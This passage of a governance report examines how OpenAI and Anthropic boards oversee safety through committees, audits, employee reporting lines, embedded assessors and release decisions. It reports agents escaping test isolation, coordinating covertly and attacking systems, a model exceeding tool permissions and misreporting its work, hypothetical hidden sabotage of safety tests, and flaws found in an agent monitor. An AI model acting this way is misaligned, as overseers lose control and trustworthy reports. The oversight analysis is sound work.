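A company that follows this model is presumed to comply, though it can choose another arrangement that suits its structure. An executive who oversees both research and safety wouldn't fit the third job, so OpenAI's directors should ask who holds it. Anthropic's directors also have reason to ask, because in October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its safety framework.

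Under the Code, the company's governing bodies should also check whether the people in these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An SSC member can therefore cite the Code when asking for staff.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work as management claims. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI developers adopt internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He drew on the standard three-lines model, in which operating teams manage the risks they create, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and auditors check both groups. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

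Schuett argued that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He called internal audit an obvious first step that might not be enough.

The incidents of 2026 support his case, because some of the worst gaps were in which systems the safeguards covered, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain noted. An auditor would list every system through which people or agents use a model and check that the safeguards are on in each. This work requires access and patience but little expertise in machine learning.

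At OpenAI, an audit team inside the Group would normally report to the Group's audit and risk committee, a committee the memorandum requires. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it existed. Whichever body the team reports to, the SSC should receive safety audits directly and have a vote on which ones the team does. At Anthropic, safety audits would naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee, with copies to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

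The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Internal auditors may examine only a company's finances, so directors should ask when the auditors last audited a safety control.

### What Anthropic sends to its board and Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required some reports when particular events occur. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate for a model. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the underlying report, and any feedback from staff or outsiders. This gave trustees a chance to object, though not a veto. The board also had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

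The officer had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material catastrophic risk, and update it regularly on other substantial breaches and overall trends. These duties did not extend to the Trust, so a trustee might learn of a breach only from a director.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Trustees should check whether each of these duties is still in the current version, especially the requirement to send them the decision before the company acts on it. If any is missing, they can ask the board to restore it or use their contractual right to request the same information.

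### Notices that nobody has to approve

Even a strict reporting rule fails if someone must first recognise that a problem is serious. Not For Private Gain, published in September 2026, describes several warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in the months before the Hugging Face attack. In May, a team noticed agents in supposedly separate test environments exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and evaluations resumed three days later. The attack began on 11 July. Outsiders don't know whether the SSC heard about any of this.

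How much warning the committee got would have depended on what triggered a notice. If the trigger had been confirmed harm to another company, the committee would have heard only after the attack. If it had been any crash or breach caused by an agent, the committee would have had about a week's warning. If it had been any agent getting round its isolation, the committee could have had up to two months. This last trigger also produces the most false alarms, but staff can observe it without anyone having to judge whether it matters.

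Capability thresholds can trigger notices in the same way. When a test score passes a set level, or staff can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the evaluation system can send the same message to management and to an address that only the committee controls. The message needs little more than the model's version, what happened, when it happened and who is handling it. The committee can test the channel by having staff stage a harmless incident and timing how long the notice takes to reach a director.

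### A confidential line for employees

A board can't learn from automatic notices that a test was quietly cancelled or that someone was pressured to change a conclusion. It depends on employees to report these things, and California now sets a legal minimum for the channels they use.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with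 authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, covering the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

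SB 53 leaves several gaps for a board to fill:

- **Who can use it.** The rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They leave out contractors, and perhaps the engineer who stumbles on a problem while doing another job. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but mainly for reports of lawbreaking.
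- **Who hears.** The reports go to officers as well as directors, so an executive may read a complaint about the executive's own project if it doesn't allege personal wrongdoing. At OpenAI, the directors in question are presumably those of the Group, which develops the models. Kolter should receive the reports through his right to the Group directors' safety information, but Paul Christiano has no such written right.
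- **How fast.** A report that just misses one quarterly update can wait three months for the next. A board can require its staff to read reports daily and pass on urgent ones within a day.

In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies called for a verifiably anonymous way for staff, including former staff, to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

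The companies' policies overlap with the law. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework lets any employee use that policy to report a suspected breach of the framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In it, Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and give them a way to take complaints about that officer to one or more directors. But a complaint about the chief executive would have gone first to someone who works closely with him. A reporting line is safer if an outside firm runs it and sends every report to a director who isn't an employee.

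Staff also need to know that they are allowed to talk to directors. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they wrote to the SSC that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Whoever is right, a written rule naming the committee's members as authorised recipients of confidential safety information would make it clearer to staff what they may tell them.

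### Does the Safety and Security Committee have staff?

Critics say the SSC has too few people to use any of these channels well. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded in November 2025, describes the committee as having "four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff". The guest was Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and belongs to the Not For Private Gain coalition. He thought the four members were a fairly good team, but said that leaving the job to volunteer directors alone would be "a big failure mode". In its statement that month, the coalition called for full-time staff and consulting experts.

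The first half of the claim is well supported. Kolter and Adam D'Angelo have other jobs, and nobody has suggested that any member serves full-time. The second half rests on a lack of public evidence. Not For Private Gain worded it more carefully in September 2026, writing that there was no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff. The Foundation had announced its first full-time hires in March, but they worked on grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. The *Report Card* later repeated the concern but cited the coalition's 2025 statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

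The committee could have help that outsiders can't see. The Group must lend staff to the Foundation under a services agreement that neither has published, and some of those staff may already work for the SSC. The closest OpenAI has come to addressing this is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had formally asked for two delays, that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. So the committee can get information when it asks, but it needs staff to work out what to ask for.

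The main change since the original criticism is Christiano's appointment, which brings the SSC to five members if the other four remain. He adds expertise, but his time is limited because he also holds a government post. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention any staff when it announced his appointment. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the risks, which is some reassurance about their motivation.

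Ten staff at a generous $1 million each would cost the Foundation $10 million a year. That is about 0.005% of its roughly $190 billion stake, so money can't be the obstacle.

### Fifty hours a month

Suppose each of the committee's five members can give ten hours a month. Reading one long system card would take all of that time. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages, and a member reading carefully, at three minutes a page, would need at least ten hours.

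| Monthly task | Hours per member | Hours for five members |
|---|---|---|
| Committee meeting | 2 | 10 |
| Private sessions with safety staff | 1 | 5 |
| Monthly report and follow-up questions | 1 | 5 |
| Reading a 200-page system card | 10 | 50 |
| **Total** | **14** | **70** |

The members could divide the card and read 40 pages each, which would cut the total to 30 hours. Dividing a document as long as Anthropic's 186-page August Risk Report would take about nine more. That would leave 11 hours for employee reports, changes to the safety framework and everything else, and only one member would have read any given page. OpenAI's cards can be much shorter. All five members could read the GPT-5 card, which has about 60 pages, in a combined 15 hours. But a committee deciding on a release should also see the evidence behind the card.

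A serious incident would demand more time than the committee has. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Looking at each for ten seconds would take one person about 194 hours, which is nearly four months of the entire committee's time. Members would still have to cover the rest of what Kolter called in an interview "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025).

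Four full-time staff at 150 hours a month each would add 600 hours, twelve times what the members have. The committee should hire them, set their pay and review their work. Staff on loan from the Group know its systems, but they may soften their findings if they expect to return to a product team. The committee should pay its staff in cash, because shares in the Group would give them a stake in the launches they examine.

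### What direct lines cost

Managers can reasonably object that a researcher who loses an argument will take it to a director and win it there. If this happens often, nobody will treat a manager's decision as final. Directors can prevent most of this by using what they hear to ask questions, and by giving instructions only as a committee and only to management. Listed companies in the US have had a similar arrangement since 2002, when Congress required their audit committees to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and their finance chiefs still run their departments.

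Directors could also receive more reports than they can read. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Spending an hour on each would take one member about seven weeks of the whole committee's time budget. Staff can sort the reports by urgency, but then they decide what directors see. To limit that power, staff can list every report in one line, including those they set aside, and a member can pick a few at random to read in full.

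Some of this will slow research, and Schuett conceded that internal audit adds friction. An audit that takes half a day from each of 20 researchers uses ten working days in total, and staff may write less candidly to each other if they expect directors to read their notes. Auditors can reduce the burden by working from existing records. Finding a problem late can delay research much more, as OpenAI found when it had to pause work on Astra.

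Schuett also warned that senior management can capture the auditors, and that an audit's quality depends on the people who do it. A committee can reduce both risks by appointing the head of audit and occasionally having outsiders repeat an audit.

The hardest risk to avoid is exposing the employee who speaks up. On a team of four, management may be able to work out who made an anonymous complaint about a particular test as soon as a director asks about it. The committee can instead include that team and two or three others in the next round of routine audits. If the auditors find the problem in the records, the committee can raise it without revealing that anyone complained. This takes longer, so it suits a dispute over testing standards better than a concern about a model that is about to launch.

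## Checking the company's account with outside assessors

Even a well-staffed safety committee gets most of its evidence from the company's employees, who can be honest and still share a mistaken view of what their tests prove. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating AI research. METR (2026) published a review of that section in May, and the updated version of the review concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such questions. A director who read only Anthropic's report would have seen the survey used as evidence without seeing METR's objections to it.

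Outsiders can also find faults in safeguards quite quickly. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, a single METR employee also found several.

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Those groups mostly measured what a model could do. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. These assessors can examine how a company trains and monitors its models, but only as far as their contracts allow, so a board needs to read the contracts to judge their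 reports.

### Who chooses the assessor, and who controls the report

Both companies choose their own assessors. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access, as well as free use of their models. Individuals, philanthropies and public bodies fund it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

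By refusing fees, METR removes one reason to please a company, but it still can't assess a lab that won't give it access. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A board could reduce this pressure by choosing the assessor itself and guaranteeing access for two or three years, whatever the first report finds.

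The sharpest dispute was over control of publication. Dario Amodei and OpenAI had both promised evaluators editorial independence in September. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. For new firms, it kept the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

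The companies' worry is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But some precautions would damage the assessment. Under one proposal, lab employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and an engineer is unlikely to tell an assessor about a cancelled test in front of a colleague from management.

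More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from evaluators that set minimum conditions for outside assessments: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Directors can use these proposals as a checklist when management brings them a draft contract with an assessor.

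### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its programme. Apollo Research, Transluce and METR evaluate models for safety. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The terms below come mainly from the announcements that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

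| Assessor | Task | Access | Talking to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. Six people for four months | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
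| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None listed for this task | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
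| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing models' internals | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a definition | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no interview rules reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons for the public |

Apollo has the most detailed procedure for disputes. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. For the other three, the main known protection is the general practice OpenAI described to Reuters, which lets evaluators reveal that it has made major redactions.

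Apollo also can't publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it or, if it has access to the monitoring records, look for the gap there. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat the engineer's account. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should ask to see every refusal, since its members have no such restriction on what they may hear.

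If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. That could expose the person most likely to have something important to tell them. For now, such an employee would do better to go to the committee, if it has a confidential line.

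### Is this what Altman promised?

On 12 September, Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Critics think the November terms fall well short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the individual members of many of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

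OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

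The critics are right about the pledge, because assessors who can speak only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages have much less access than a typical employee. But narrow work can still be valuable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, which is the company's largest. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine, among other things, how test results inform release decisions.

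None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz noticed this gap, which is the biggest one for a board. Goodfire is the furthest from checking this, since its findings are primarily for the researchers whose models it studies. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The SSC could fill the gap by appointing a fifth assessor itself, and Clause 13 of the California memorandum gives it a good argument that management can't refuse the necessary access.

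### Anthropic's three evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to employee-level access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review if an assessment needs them.

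Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. The team is closed off even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

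The other two evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The third adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator known to have it.

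SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. For now, a trustee should remember that management can block publication of an unfavourable review.

Accenture, the consulting company, works through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Its tasks include attacking Anthropic's models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that in September Anthropic described the role's access as "comparable to an employee's", though Anthropic was still working out the details. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships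 except METR's as early, with more limited access and publication rights. Directors should find out which description now applies to Accenture.

Accenture's independence also needs checking. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. For a firm with annual revenue of about $70 billion, $200 million a year is too little to create real dependence. But Accenture makes money helping businesses deploy AI, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that would frighten its clients.

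### Getting the findings to the board

None of the accounts of OpenAI's terms mention the SSC or the Foundation's board as a recipient of findings from Apollo, METR, Transluce or Goodfire. Reuters and Clubic describe what METR, SecureBio and Accenture may publish about Anthropic, but not whether any of them report directly to its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors and trustees should therefore check who receives the findings under each contract. If only management does, directors may not learn about a serious problem until the public does, or until management has spent weeks negotiating the wording.

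The public version of an assessment can also leave out the most useful evidence. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

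Competition may justify hiding the redacted evidence from rivals, but not from Anthropic's directors, who already owe the company confidentiality. Directors should read the full version, especially because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were very uncertain about it. Trustees are in a weaker position because Anthropic can withhold some information from the Trust, so a director may have to explain the evidence to them in terms the company permits.

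A board can solve most of these problems with one clause in each assessor's contract. The clause would require the assessor to send its full findings to the safety committee on the day it sends them to management, meet the committee without management present, and share any list of information the company refused to provide. If the company refused a request for monitoring records, for example, directors would know to send their own staff to check the monitoring.

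### The dismissals of October 2026

Assessors also rely on the employees who help them, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers the company dismissed in early October, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

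Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and others described how he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang did not describe the same accusation, but warned that staff who worked closely with outside groups could be next.

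OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedded assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

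These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over the way he shared information with METR, and it could have done that without punishing him for his views on safety. But he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether he broke a reasonable rule.

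The SSC is in a much better position to find out. It can ask for the investigation file, question the three researchers and ask METR what it received. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees may now tell assessors as little as possible. Written rules on what a contact may share would help. So would requiring the committee's approval before management dismisses an assessor's main contact. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but on narrow terms.

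### How much an assessor can see in a sample

No amount of access gives an assessor time to read everything. Suppose a model sabotages a safety test once in every 10,000 runs, and an assessor reads 5,000 transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, chosen at random. Each transcript has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

*1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39*

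The assessor has about a 39% chance of seeing sabotage in the 5,000 transcripts, and a 61% chance of truthfully reporting that they contained none. If the model hides its actions well enough that a reader would recognise only half the cases, the chance of finding any falls to 22%.

The assessor would need to read about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or roughly a quarter of the working time of a six-person team over four months. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's arrangement at Anthropic. He argued that six people with an employee's access also have as many documents to read as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's industry sells security services, but the estimate of reading time supports his argument.

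A targeted search can do much better. If the company's monitor flags 1% of all transcripts and catches 80% of the sabotage, about one flagged transcript in 125 would contain sabotage, and an assessor who read 500 of them would have a 98% chance of finding a case. But the assessor would be relying on the company's own monitor. Sabotage that the monitor can't detect would be no more common among the flagged transcripts than elsewhere, so part of the sample should still be random.

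How the company assembles the records matters even more than how many of them an assessor reads. If all the sabotage occurs in one test environment that produces 2% of the transcripts, and the company leaves that environment out, the assessor will find no sabotage however many transcripts they read. If the company includes it, the assessor would need to read only about 600 transcripts from that environment to have a 95% chance of finding a case. A board should therefore ask who drew the sample, what full set of records it came from, and which systems that set left out. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so a clean result would not support any claim about other runs.

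### Audit requirements and the example of financial auditors

Most of these arrangements are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Reuters noted that it did not explain how the independent reviews should work. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Directors can make the accord more useful by having the external auditor report to the board committee.

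States are starting to write audits into law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 and California's newer auditing laws are also relevant. A board should ask its lawyers when any duties under them begin, who may appoint the auditor and who receives the report, because a law that merely requires an audit could let a company hire a friendly firm to examine a narrow subject.

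OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed under the EU's code of practice to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the gravest risks. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for evaluators and found none who were qualified.

Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or limit their access by contract. Financial auditors are a closer comparison, because the companies they audit hire and pay them.

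That arrangement once gave auditors strong reasons to be lenient. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress put each listed company's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, in charge of the auditor. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The law also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

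A safety committee could adopt nearly all of this without waiting for a law. It could appoint and pay the assessors, decide disputes over access and redactions, and refuse to treat a firm as an assessor while it also helps management build or sell models. Under that rule, Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs would count as useful consulting, not as a check on the company. Tom's Hardware mentions critics of private auditors who see conflicts of interest like those in accounting and think only state regulation would be enough. They have a point, because a committee can't create a common standard for assessors' work or a body to inspect them.

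Listed companies must also announce within four business days that their financial auditor has resigned or been replaced, and disclose any recent serious disagreements. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A lab's board could promise the same for its safety assessors, which would discourage management from ending an assessment just as the assessors began to find problems.

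## Deciding whether a model may be released

A board's information matters most when management wants to launch a model. Directors have to decide by a deadline, often with some tests unfinished, and a launch is hard to reverse once customers depend on the model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the first decision, and outsiders know little about what the directors do next.

### Who decides at OpenAI

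Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. So on paper, a model that leadership has approved will launch unless the SSC steps in. The committee's unpublished contract with OpenAI Group may give it a stronger right.

OpenAI has also described the SSC as overseeing "major model releases", which leaves open who decides whether a release is major. The release of ChatGPT might not have counted as major. The committee could define the term itself, for example, as any model that outperforms its predecessor on a dangerous ability or gains new tools.

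OpenAI's practice may be stricter than its written procedure. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 about requests the committee had made "prior to final review", so the committee seems to review at least some models before launch. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this had slowed its releases.

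### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The February 2026 revision rolled back the commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Directors should check who approves releases under the current version.

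Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, so Anthropic's directors can stop any release with four of their seven votes, whether or not the policy gives them that power.

The Trust can't halt a launch itself, and replacing a director over one will usually take too long to stop it. Trustees have more influence if they act before a model is ready. For example, they could ask the board to resolve that no model near a capability threshold may launch until the safety and risk committee, whose known members the Trust chose, has voted on it. The board would need four votes to pass this resolution once, rather than four votes every time it wanted to stop a launch.

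### The record on releases

The first release the SSC is known to have reviewed is o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, in 2024. The committee reviewed the safety criteria and test results before the launch, according to OpenAI's account in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. But OpenAI launched the model on 12 September, three days before its board passed the resolution that set out the committee's authority. The SSC could only make recommendations at that point, so its review is not evidence that directors could have stopped the launch. Sam Altman was probably still a member, and OpenAI did not report that the committee had asked for any changes.

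In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he answered the question under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. His testimony, which Not For Private Gain quoted, was about two formal requests for delay.

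This testimony is the best evidence that the SSC affects launches. It covers roughly 20 months after the committee became independent. Kolter did not name the models in the passage quoted, and the reasons for the delays and their length aren't public. He also spoke of requests, which management could have refused, and no public case shows what happens when it does. The lack of pushback he described could mean that management respects the committee or that the committee asked for little.

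The decision on **GPT-6 Astra** was harder. OpenAI slowed the model's progress towards release on 7 August 2026 because of its hacking ability, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later OpenAI launched Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

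At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions. A limited set of organisations got the rest of the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity.

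Executives explained these choices to reporters. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI. The public record does not show whether the SSC voted on the release, set the limits or heard about them afterwards.

If the committee did review Astra, it had no agreed standard to apply. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, because the 2025 version did not set out safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI designated Astra Critical without making the update, and argued that the company was improvising protections when it needed them. The protections may still have been good, but directors could compare them only with management's opinion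 of what was enough.

OpenAI aimed to launch **GPT-6.1 Astra** in October, but said on 28 September that it would not release the model. The model had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes used outside tools without asking permission, even when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

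The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. CBS News and the Associated Press both attributed the decision to delay the model to OpenAI, and neither mentioned its Safety and Security Committee. The public record does not show whether directors made the decision, approved it or only learned of it.

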